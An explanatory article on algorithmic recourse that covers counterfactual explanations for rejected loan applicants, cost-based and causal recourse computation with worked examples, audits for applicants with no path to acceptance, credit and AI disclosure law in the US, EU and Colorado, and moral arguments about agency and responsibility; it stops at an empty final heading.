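# Algorithmic recourse: telling rejected people how to be accepted, what it costs them, and whether it helps or harms

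## What algorithmic recourse is and how a recommendation is computed

Algorithmic recourse is the practice of telling people rejected by an automated system what they could change to be accepted. For example, when software rejects a bank loan application, the applicant wants to know what would have to be different next time. Researchers ask the same question about hiring, university admission, bail and medical treatment, but loans are the standard example and the easiest case to calculate with.

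*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists several definitions of recourse: a set of changes a person can undertake, a person's ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model, and a process for reversing unfavourable decisions by "algorithms and bureaucracies". Only the first is something a computer can search for, so most technical work uses recourse to mean a set of changes that the applicant can make and that would lead to acceptance. This differs from an appeal, which challenges the decision without changing the applicant's situation.

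### From features to a decision

The institution (a bank, an employer, an agency) has a record of each applicant's features x, which are facts such as income, debt and years in the current job. A model turns these features into a score s(x), often an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and the institution picks a threshold τ. The decision f(x) is "accept" when s(x) ≥ τ and "refuse" when s(x) < τ. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses this set-up, as does most of the field.

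The decision boundary is the set of feature values at which refusal turns into acceptance. If there are only two features, we can plot each applicant as a point on a sheet of paper, and the boundary is a line that separates refused applicants from accepted ones. Recourse gives refused applicants a way to cross that line.

### Where the idea came from

The field grew out of a legal dispute. In 2017 lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and what such an explanation could contain when a model has millions of internal variables. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling applicants which facts would have changed the decision, without explaining how the model works internally. For example, a lender could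 tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. They called such a statement a counterfactual explanation and intended it to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change the next one. Work on recourse developed from the last of these aims.

Many counterfactuals fit any refusal (£90,000 would also have done), so Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change, the "closest possible world" in the language of the philosophers they drew on. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the applicant's features, looking for the hypothetical applicant z that minimises

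> λ · (s(z) − target)² + d(x, z)

The squared term penalizes a z whose score misses the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the real applicant and the hypothetical one. It divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies across the population, then sums the results. The procedure raises the weight λ step by step until the score comes close enough to the target.

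One of their tests shows why this is not yet advice. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what would bring each student to an average prediction. For two Black students with below-average predictions, the nearest counterfactual was a higher exam score and being white. This result is valuable as a diagnosis because it exposes a prediction that depends on race, but it is useless as a recommendation because the students cannot change their race.

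In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) restricted the search to changes a person could carry out and replaced the distance measure with a cost function. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) still treats their version as the standard one for linear models.

### The standard problem

In symbols, the problem is to

> minimise c(x, z) over all z such that f(z) = accept and z ∈ A(x)

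Here x is the applicant as recorded today, z is the same applicant after the changes, c(x, z) is the cost function, which assigns a number to the effort of getting from x to z, and A(x) is the set of feature values this applicant could reach. The solution is the lowest-cost version of the applicant that is both accepted and within reach. Ustun and colleagues write the formula in terms of the change, a = z − x, instead of z, which is equivalent. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, drop A(x) and give every forbidden change a cost so large that the search never picks it.

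The set A(x) is where common sense enters, feature by feature:

- *Immutable* features stay as they are, whatever the applicant does. Birthplace is one.
- *One-directional* features move only one way. Age goes up, and a person without a doctorate can earn one but nobody can hand it back.
- *Actionable* features can move in either direction, within limits. Income, debt and the number of credit cards belong here, though the number of cards has to stay whole.

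Deciding which features count as actionable is partly a moral choice. Marital status can change, for example, but Ustun and colleagues say it should not count as actionable.

The lowest-cost recommendation usually lies on the decision boundary, so it takes the applicant just far enough to be accepted. Suppose a recommended profile z lies well inside the acceptance region. A straight line from the applicant's current profile x to z must cross the boundary. If cost increases along that line, the crossing point has a lower cost than z and already counts as accepted, so z can't be the lowest-cost recommendation. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for any cost that increases in this way. In practice, whole-number features can force a slight overshoot, and some newer methods add a penalty for unusual profiles, which can push the recommendation further inside the region.

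### A loan, worked through

Take a bank that looks at two features, both in units of $10,000:

> score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, accept at 4 or more

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000 scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, which is two points short. Each extra $10,000 of income adds two points, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Each $10,000 of debt paid off adds three, so paying off about $6,667 is also enough.

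Which route the bank should recommend depends on the cost function. Suppose $10,000 of extra income takes 5 units of effort and $10,000 of debt repayment takes 6. Every route below ends on the boundary, with a score of exactly 4.

| Route | Change in income | Change in debt | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | +$10,000 | none | 5 |
| Half of each | +$5,000 | −$3,333 | 4.5 |
| Shortest straight line | +$3,077 | −$4,615 | 4.31 |
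| Debt only | none | −$6,667 | 4 |

Repaying debt takes the least effort overall, even though it takes more effort per dollar than raising income, because each unit of effort adds 0.5 points when spent on debt and only 0.4 when spent on income. The third row is the nearest accepted point in straight-line distance, but reaching it takes more effort than repaying debt, so minimising distance and minimising effort can lead to different recommendations.

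Small changes to the inputs can change the recommendation. If debt repayment took more than 7.5 units of effort per $10,000, the bank should recommend the raise. If the applicant could pay off no more than $5,000, the best plan would be to do that and find another $2,500 of income, for an effort of 4.25. Someone on a fixed pension of $15,000 scores 3 even with no debt, so A(x) contains no accepted point and the calculation should report that no recourse exists.

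### Finding the answer in a real model

The search for a recommendation can be done by hand with two features, but not with sixteen. Ustun and colleagues handle linear models, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit, as in the loan above. They give each actionable feature a grid of possible new values, assign each value a precomputed cost, and use an integer-programming solver, which is standard software for finding the best combination of discrete choices. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the lowest-cost action or a proof that no available action would get the person accepted.

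The proof is unusual. When an ordinary search finds nothing, it can't show whether the applicant has no recourse or the search missed it.

To give the applicant a choice, the procedure solves the problem again and again, each time ruling out the combinations of features already used. The result is a list that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. Their illustration, for an invented applicant refused credit, offers three options: go from five credit cards to three, or cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. For costs they count percentiles. Moving from the middle of the income distribution to the 60th percentile counts as ten percentiles of effort, and so does the same shift in any other feature unless an expert says otherwise. (Whether such a number measures anybody's real effort is a separate matter.)

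The same tool can audit a model before anyone uses it. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on records of 30,000 credit card customers, using a penalty that removes more features as it grows stronger. With the weakest penalties, everyone had a way to be accepted, but as the penalty increased, fewer and fewer people did. Prediction error barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice. Ustun and colleagues traced the problem to a single feature, a flag for customers who had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which no later conduct can erase. They suggest replacing it with a flag for *recent* default.

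Few modern models are linear, and there are now many methods for computing recourse. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 of them and sorts them into six families. Ustun and colleagues' method is one of the solvers, which can guarantee the best answer but become very slow on large models. Wachter and colleagues introduced the gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the applicant's profile in the direction that raises the score fastest. These scale well but can end at a profile that no real person has. The other four families search in a compressed representation of the data, fit a simple model that approximates the original near the applicant, try variations more or less at random, or move towards the profiles of real people whom the model accepts. Nearly all of these methods solve much the same problem and differ mainly in how they search.

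### When one change brings another

In the worked example, the applicant could change debt without changing income, but changing one feature often changes another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. The obvious way to do this is to change jobs, but that resets length of employment to zero, so the applicant may be rejected again despite the higher income. Waiting for a raise in the current job improves both features, so a smaller raise than the lender recommended would be enough.

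Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they treated features as independent. This suited part of their purpose, which was to help people spot errors in their records, because a wrong entry for income does not make the entry for savings wrong. They also thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and to explain to lay readers. Treating features as independent becomes a problem when someone uses the output as a plan.

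Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, rebuilt the problem around a causal model. This is a set of equations, one per feature, that describe how each feature arises from the features that cause it plus whatever the records leave out. Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender accepts when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant stands at $200,000. Changing one feature at a time, the applicant needs either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. Now suppose that people put 30% of their salary into savings (a crude rule, but it serves). The calculation then runs in three steps:

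1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 in the bank came from somewhere else.
2. Make the change, here a salary of $85,000.
3. Recompute everything downstream. Thirty per cent of $85,000 is $25,500, and with the applicant's own $2,500 the balance comes to $28,000.

The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, exactly enough. A $10,000 raise adds $25,000 to the total, and by Karimi and colleagues' cost function it takes about half the effort of saving the extra $5,000 directly.

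The formal change is small. The search now runs over actions instead of end points, and the effort counted includes the action but not the changes it causes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) compares the two searches to a mountaineer looking for shelter. The nearest hut in a straight line may not be the quickest to reach, and a map of the terrain shows the route as well as the destination. In the two-feature loan above, if every extra $10,000 of income also led the applicant to pay off $2,000 of debt, a raise of about $7,700 would suffice, at an effort of 3.85. Raising income would then take less effort than reducing debt, so the recommendation would change.

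A causal model can also represent a kind of feature that the earlier sorting missed. An applicant cannot change a credit score directly, but it rises when they pay debts regularly. Karimi and colleagues class it as mutable but non-actionable.

Karimi and colleagues tried both approaches on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, the feature-by-feature recommendation was to wait six years, while the causal recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the feature-by-feature advice cost on average 39% more than the causal advice under one type of model and 65% more under another. Those percentages deserve some caution because the researchers chose the cost function and fitted the causal equations themselves, using simple linear regressions. They also proved that when the causal model is right, its lowest-cost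 action never costs more than a successful feature-by-feature one.

Ignoring causal effects can also make the recommended change too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by one unit, and an applicant who is half a unit short. Earning half a unit more looks sufficient, but people who earn more tend to spend more. If half of any raise goes to extra spending, an applicant who earns half a unit more will be rejected again, because they need a full unit. If the whole raise goes to extra spending, no raise is large enough.

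Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely available, but point out that a method without one implicitly assumes that no feature affects any other. Plečko and colleagues relax a further assumption, that everything unrecorded about the applicant stays the same between attempts. They model the second attempt as related to the first but not identical, since a student who resits an exam after attending office hours has the same ability but may have had less sleep. A 2020 survey by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues found that the large majority of methods still solved the easier problem of finding the nearest accepted profile.

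### What the standard problem takes for granted

Even with a correct causal model, a recommendation of this kind rests on further assumptions:

- **Known costs.** Whoever writes the cost function knows how hard each change is for this particular applicant.
- **A fixed model.** The same model and the same threshold will be in place when the applicant comes back.
- **No competition.** The formula contains a single applicant, so acceptance cannot depend on how many other people follow the same advice.
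- **Real improvement.** The changes that raise the score also make the applicant better qualified, for example more likely to repay.
- **No side effects.** A change that helps with this decision does no harm elsewhere in the applicant's life, an assumption that Barocas and colleagues single out as easy to overlook.

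## Reasons, recommendations and appeals, and what the law requires

A refusal notice can explain the decision, advise the applicant on how to reverse it, or give grounds for contesting it as wrong, unlawful or based on false data. Wachter and colleagues hoped that a single counterfactual could serve all three purposes. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that the purposes often diverge, so a notice written for one may fail the others.

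### One refusal, two true statements

Their example is a 65-year-old whose bank refuses a loan because of an automated score. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant either of two things:

- **Retirement:** the bank would have approved the loan for someone five to ten years younger.
- **Debt:** the bank would have approved it if the applicant owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more.

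Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suppose that age weighed most heavily in the decision and that the retirement statement lies closest to the decision boundary. It therefore explains the refusal well, but nobody can act on it. The debt statement gives the applicant something to do, at least in principle, and hides the main reason. Someone who received only the debt statement would reasonably conclude that the bank had turned them down over their finances. For this reason Sullivan and Kasirzadeh hold that the debt statement does not aim at understanding the decision. They cite an earlier argument by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien that advice of this kind is a recommendation and not an explanation. (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also rank understanding above recourse on moral grounds, which is a separate argument.)

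The choice between the two statements also affects whether the applicant complains. An applicant given the retirement statement learns that the bank counted age against them, which may be unlawful. With only the debt statement, they would have no reason to suspect this, even if they had a good discrimination claim.

Contesting a decision can also require information that neither statement contains. In the worked loan example, an applicant with a recorded debt of $20,000 could be accepted by paying off $6,667. But suppose someone entered the debt incorrectly and it is really $13,000. The correct score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1.3 = 4.1, just above the bank's threshold of 4, so the applicant already qualifies and does not need to pay the $6,667. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know the debt figure in the bank's file and where it came from, and needs to reach someone with the power to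 correct it.

The word "recourse" makes these differences easy to miss. In ordinary English it means a way to get help, often through an appeal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that researchers adopted the word for advice on changing oneself, and that the name may make this advice seem morally better than it is.

### Applicants whom no change would help

The 65-year-old had a second route to acceptance, but some applicants have none. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows how this can happen with a model that uses only whether the applicant is 60 or over and whether they have savings of at least 60,000.

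In their invented data, 30 of the 40 younger applicants with savings repay their loans, but only 10 of the 50 without savings do. The most accurate model therefore accepts younger savers and refuses younger non-savers, who can get in by saving. Among older applicants, 10 of the 40 with savings repay, as do 10 of the 30 without. Most older applicants default with or without savings, so the most accurate model refuses all 70. Saving can't get an older applicant accepted, even though 20 of the 70 would have repaid. This outcome doesn't require anyone to intend it, because it follows from making the most accurate prediction for each group.

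Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, built a test for such cases. For each refused applicant, their program tries to list every set of feature values the person could reach and checks the model's decision on each one. Any acceptance proves that recourse exists. If the model refuses every set, the applicant has no recourse, unless the list is incomplete, in which case the program reports the result as inconclusive. The test works with any type of model because it needs only the model's decisions, but the features must take a limited number of values.

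The program applied only constraints that hold for everybody. For example, nobody gets younger, and adding two years to an account history also adds two years to the applicant's age. People also face individual limits, such as illness or lack of money, so the test tends to undercount those who have no way to be accepted.

Kothari and colleagues ran it on three public credit datasets. They used a linear model (logistic regression) and two methods that combine many decision trees (XGBoost and random forests). The table gives the share of refused applicants for whom no feasible change led to acceptance.

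| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Kaggle credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest predicted repayment about equally well, but the random forest left many more people with no way to be accepted. A lender that ran this test before choosing a model could have picked XGBoost and left fewer applicants in that position without losing accuracy.

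None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the rate among real lenders. For XGBoost on the home-equity data, Cheon and colleagues report 53.1% where Kothari and colleagues report 22.3%, although the two teams share a member and their figures for the other two models match. The most likely explanation is that the teams fitted XGBoost differently. If so, a technical choice that applicants don't see can more than double the number of people with no recourse.

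Exclusion can also perpetuate itself. A lender learns who repays only from the people it accepts, so applicants who can never be accepted cannot show, by repaying, that the model is wrong about them.

Standard recourse tools often fail to detect when an applicant has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues' solver can prove that no action is available, but it can only account for constraints on individual features. When Kothari and colleagues gave it simple constraints of this kind, about 99% of people in the home-equity data appeared to have recourse under logistic regression. When they added rules that link features, they found that 22.2% of refused applicants had none.

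In the main comparison, the solver gave impossible recommendations to 41.1% of refused applicants. DiCE, a counterfactual generator that works with many types of model, did worse with XGBoost. It gave impossible recommendations to 42.1% and found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse, so only about 15% got advice they could follow. An impossible recommendation is harder for the lender to notice than an error message because it looks just like a good one.

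### Notices that name features the applicant cannot use

American lenders usually send reason codes instead of recommendations. A reason code, such as "length of employment", identifies a feature that counted against the applicant but not how much it must change. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose the codes with SHAP or LIME, two methods that score each feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. Lenders then list the highest-scoring features in the rejection letter.

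However, a feature can contribute heavily to a refusal and still not help the applicant reverse it, because some features, such as age, can't be changed. A feature that the applicant can change may also have too little effect to get them accepted, like savings for the older applicants above.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, meaning the share of possible changes to a single feature that would lead to acceptance. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would secure acceptance, so that feature scores 1. Cutting the loans to two or zero would also work, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Age scores 0.

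They then tested what SHAP and LIME would put in a letter that lists up to four features. Under logistic regression on the home-equity data, refused applicants fell into three groups:

- 41.0% could be accepted by changing one feature.
- 36.8% had to change two or more together.
- 22.2% had no recourse at all.

So even an ideal list of single features would have helped only 41.0%. SHAP listed at least one feature that would work by itself for 22.7% of refused applicants, and LIME did so for 7.3%. On the German data, 74.2% of refused applicants had such a feature, but SHAP didn't list one for anyone. Choosing the top four only from features that people can change raised SHAP's figure on the home-equity data to just 29.7%.

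This test is strict on reason codes because it fails a letter that names two features that would work only in combination, but it is also lenient because it gives credit for naming a useful feature even when the applicant could not guess how to change it. On the Kaggle data, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing that to 66% would have secured the loan, but reducing it further to 55% would not. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100 and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 *less*, which nobody would try after reading "income" in a refusal letter. Both cases come from an XGBoost model, and a lender could rule out such reversals by using a linear one.

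For applicants whom no change would help, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. This avoids sending people after changes that cannot work, but it also removes the information they would need to contest the decision. An older applicant refused because of age would not be told that age was the reason. Cheon and colleagues point out that American notices are supposed to expose discrimination and errors as well as support recourse. A lender that reported only the features applicants could change to get approved would give up on the first two aims.

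### Does the law require recourse?

The law now gives refused applicants some right to recourse if that means a chance to challenge the decision, but very little if it means being told what changes would lead to acceptance. The table compares American credit law, the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Reasons | Correction of data | Human review | Path to acceptance |
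|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes, the principal reasons | Under a separate law | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes, how the system used the applicant's data | Yes | Yes, for many fully automated decisions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The system's role; draft rules add principal reasons | Yes | Where "commercially reasonable" | No |

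#### Credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant its principal reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific. Telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The requirement does not oblige lenders to recommend changes. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender does not even have to describe how or why a feature counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would be enough. The usual limit of four reasons also comes from regulatory guidance, which is why Cheon and colleagues tested lists of that length.

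In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued circulars applying these duties to AI. The Bureau's position was that a lender cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by citing the complexity of its model. The circulars are guidance, and the duty does not depend on them because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

If age was the principal reason for rejecting the 65-year-old, an American lender would have to disclose it and could not send only the debt statement. The lender would not have to recommend a way to be accepted. Age is a protected characteristic under the Act, with some exceptions, so the disclosure might help the applicant more than any financial advice.

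Neither the Act nor Regulation B gives the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Applicants can dispute inaccurate entries in their credit reports under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

#### The European Union

These laws come closest to counterfactuals in a judgment about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria refused the contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it sent her information showing her credit standing as very good. It also said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

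In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The institution must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The agency therefore also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that lost her the contract.

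The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that the court in Vienna "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. In its press release, the Court similarly wrote that giving such information "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment therefore allows a national court to accept this kind of counterfactual as one way of explaining a profile, but does not require it.

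Even an institution that chose this method would not have to provide recourse, because the variation need not be a change the applicant can make. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed date of birth, address and sex among the kinds of data behind CK's score. If Dun & Bradstreet told her that a man with the same record would have passed, she would have strong grounds for complaint but would not learn what she could do to pass.

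This fits the main purpose that the Court of Justice of the European Union gave for the right to information, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them those rights, along with human intervention, when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects and rests on a contract or on consent. Other provisions let people see the data an institution holds about them and have errors corrected. These rights would help an applicant whose bank had recorded the wrong debt, but an applicant with an accurate record and a low score would get a hearing without being told how to be accepted next time.

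The judgment also limits the trade-secret defence. An institution that relies on secrecy must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used for credit scoring and recruitment. The EU is phasing in the rules for these systems. The applicant can ask the institution for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human made the final choice, so it covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Article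 86 does not itself provide for correction, a new decision or advice on how to qualify.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It exempts some institutions and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

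After an unfavourable decision, the institution has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played. It must also tell applicants how to request more information and use their rights. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, would also require the institution to state its principal reasons "with specificity". The statute does not mention principal reasons.

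The draft's examples show how little this would help someone planning a second application. A notice that cites the applicant's "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough under the draft, but the applicant still would not know what score to aim for, or whether moving to a better-paid job would set them back.

The draft requires more disclosure about hidden judgments. If an employer rejected someone based on a socioeconomic status it had inferred from their job history and location, it would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. If a landlord demanded a larger deposit because of a risk score, the landlord would have to tell the tenant the score (82 out of 100 in the draft's example) and what data produced it. These details are more useful for challenging a decision than for adapting to it.

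These requirements may change, since the department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The Chamber also asked that businesses have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

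The Colorado statute itself gives applicants rights to correction and human review. Applicants can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore ask to correct a wrong debt figure, but would need human review to contest a score they think underestimates them. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. This is a serious standard, but the institution has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so how much the right helps applicants will depend on how regulators interpret those words.

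The law gives applicants no right to sue if an institution violates the new duties. Only the attorney general can act on violations, and must usually give the institution 60 days to fix them if that seems possible.

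## Agency, trust and responsibility: the moral arguments

The law rarely requires institutions to tell applicants how to get accepted, so the case for doing it is mainly moral. Later writers usually start from *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020). That paper uses "recourse" broadly, to include appeals, and says people have it when they can reverse harmful decisions and know that they can.

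### The argument from planning and trust

The argument begins with what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls robust goods, which are benefits people can count on even if circumstances change. Friends, for example, would still treat each other well if one of them lost a job or fell ill. People value friendship partly for this reliability, which is why "fair-weather friend" is an insult. Similarly, an honest person tells the truth even when lying would benefit them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that institutions and machines can provide robust goods. Their example is a fail-safe nuclear reactor, which protects people from radiation even when a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake.

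This supports recourse only if an assurance benefits even people who never use it. That is plausible, because fire insurance gives homeowners peace of mind even if their houses never burn down. But people have to know about an assurance to benefit in this way, so an appeals office that nobody has heard of can correct mistakes without giving anyone peace of mind.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the bank refuses the loan, the plan fails. They also cite a study of suspended driving licences in New Jersey, in which 42% of the people affected reported losing their jobs. Of those who lost their jobs, 45% could not find another, and 88% of those who did earned less. People exposed to shocks like this have little reason to make long-term plans unless they can expect to put things right.

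The New Jersey figures show how far the effects of one bad decision can spread, but not that recourse is the best protection. A suspended driver might gain more from a decent bus service. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano hold that people can plan reasonably after a refusal only if they know what it would take to get a better decision. This seems too strong, because someone who learns early that no bank will ever give them a mortgage can plan to rent. The premise is most convincing when people are refused something essential that they can't get elsewhere, such as a residence permit or disability benefits, and much weaker when they are refused a store credit card.

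Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that recourse is itself a robust good. They distinguish reversing a single decision from being able to reverse such decisions in general, and a list of changes covers only one refusal by one model. Applicants have the broader ability only if they can realistically make the recommended changes, those changes still work when they reapply, and they can count on similar help if they are refused again.

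Rejected applicants also need a way to challenge mistakes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think that people in an error-filled system without appeals are at least as badly off as people in an error-free system that offers no understandable way to reverse a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes forward-looking advice from backward-looking contestation. People need both to plan, so an institution that offers advice but no appeals gives them only part of what they need. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draft a notice that provides both. It lists the changes that would lead to acceptance, tells applicants whom to contact if they think their profile already fits, and gives everyone else a deadline for making the changes.

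Finally, if recourse is valuable, it should be generally available. That is possible for a bank that lends to everyone who qualifies, but a university with 100 places can't admit all 500 people who followed its advice. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies cases where many people seek recourse from the same provider and one person's success can affect the others' options.

Some applicants should also stay refused. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only route to a licence is risky surgery. For such cases they propose a limit on burden. Above it, the notice would still describe the least burdensome route but warn that it is probably too onerous. They suggest counting how often this happens, because a high count would point to a problem that individuals cannot solve. The proposal is sensible, but it weakens the promise that recourse will be generally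 available. People with little money or time will probably reach the limit most often, and they are the people the argument is most meant to protect.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer a Kantian argument for the same conclusion, as an alternative to the one based on Pettit. On this view, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and recourse helps people do both. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) calls recourse research a major advance but objects that it usually starts after the goal has been fixed. A recommendation can show an applicant how to qualify for a mortgage without helping them decide whether they want one. Recourse therefore helps people pursue goals more than it helps them choose goals, although people do choose partly by considering what they can achieve.

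### Who has to change

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh oppose what they call the recourse-first view, on which the best explanation is the one the applicant can act on. They object, among other things, that it shifts responsibility from the institution to the applicant. They compare this to explaining an apartment fire. Fires have many causes, and people tend to blame the one an explanation mentions. If a tenant left a pan on the stove and the landlord never repaired the smoke alarm, it is true that the tenant should have watched the pan, but an explanation that mentions only the pan leaves out the landlord's share of the blame.

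A refusal can have several causes. An applicant may have too much debt, but the bank also chose the features, the training data and the threshold. A standard recourse search varies only the applicant's details, so it can only recommend changes for the applicant to make.

Telling people what they can do to be accepted doesn't mean blaming them for being rejected. A doctor can recommend exercise to a patient with an inherited heart condition without implying that the patient caused it. Whether a refusal notice comes across as blame depends on its wording and its reader, so answering that question takes evidence from real applicants as well as philosophical argument.

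Supporters of recourse share some of the worry. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that an overly burdensome recommendation suggests to applicants who don't follow it that they have only themselves to blame. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly argues that advice that ignores applicants' circumstances could leave them worse off than no advice, because they would take the blame for failing to reverse a refusal when they never had a feasible option. Disadvantages caused by the structure of society would then look like personal failures.

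Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse carries hidden norms about how to live. Advice to work longer hours, for instance, implies that paid work matters more than looking after a sick parent. Even if an institution says it is only reporting what its model rewards, someone still decided which features applicants can reasonably change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and outside experts to decide which changes are realistic, rather than programmers alone. They point out that software may treat "open a savings account" as an easy step when an undocumented immigrant may be unable to take it.

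The political theorist Pamuk replied directly to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano in *Beyond Transparency* (2025). She accepts that a correct counterfactual increases what a person can achieve. But she argues that people have to take it on authority, because it gives them too little information to judge whether the demand on them is reasonable. She concludes that whoever selects the counterfactual gains power over how they live.

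She asks readers to imagine a child-protection agency using such a system. Software already helps some American agencies assess the risk that a child will be harmed at home. If it also told parents how to keep their children, the advice might range from being on time for appointments to giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

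Caseworkers make demands of this kind too, but Pamuk thinks automation makes the problem worse because people can't argue their case in person and statistical advice is less likely to make intuitive sense. People who comply also make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. An agency could meet the first concern by keeping a human in charge of each case, but the others are harder to fix. Her argument is about governments, and it applies to banks only to the extent that applicants can't go elsewhere.

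Pamuk would rather have officials publicly justify the whole system, including what it optimises and who gains and loses from it. This puts responsibility back on the people who built and bought the system. But public justification is slow, and a parent whose child the agency has just removed also needs to know what to do this week.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the complaint that recourse distracts from deeper problems. They answer that society can both reduce insecurity and offer recourse, and that the privileged already have recourse. Wealthy people hire lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and well-connected people get their children into university through back channels. Extending recourse to others would therefore make access to it more equal.

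This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish recourse, but the examples also support the critics. In each one, a privileged person gets the decision changed without changing themselves, while algorithmic recourse, in the narrow sense, tells everyone else how to change themselves. Only the appeals half of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's proposal offers ordinary applicants something like what the wealthy already have.

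### Picking a convenient explanation

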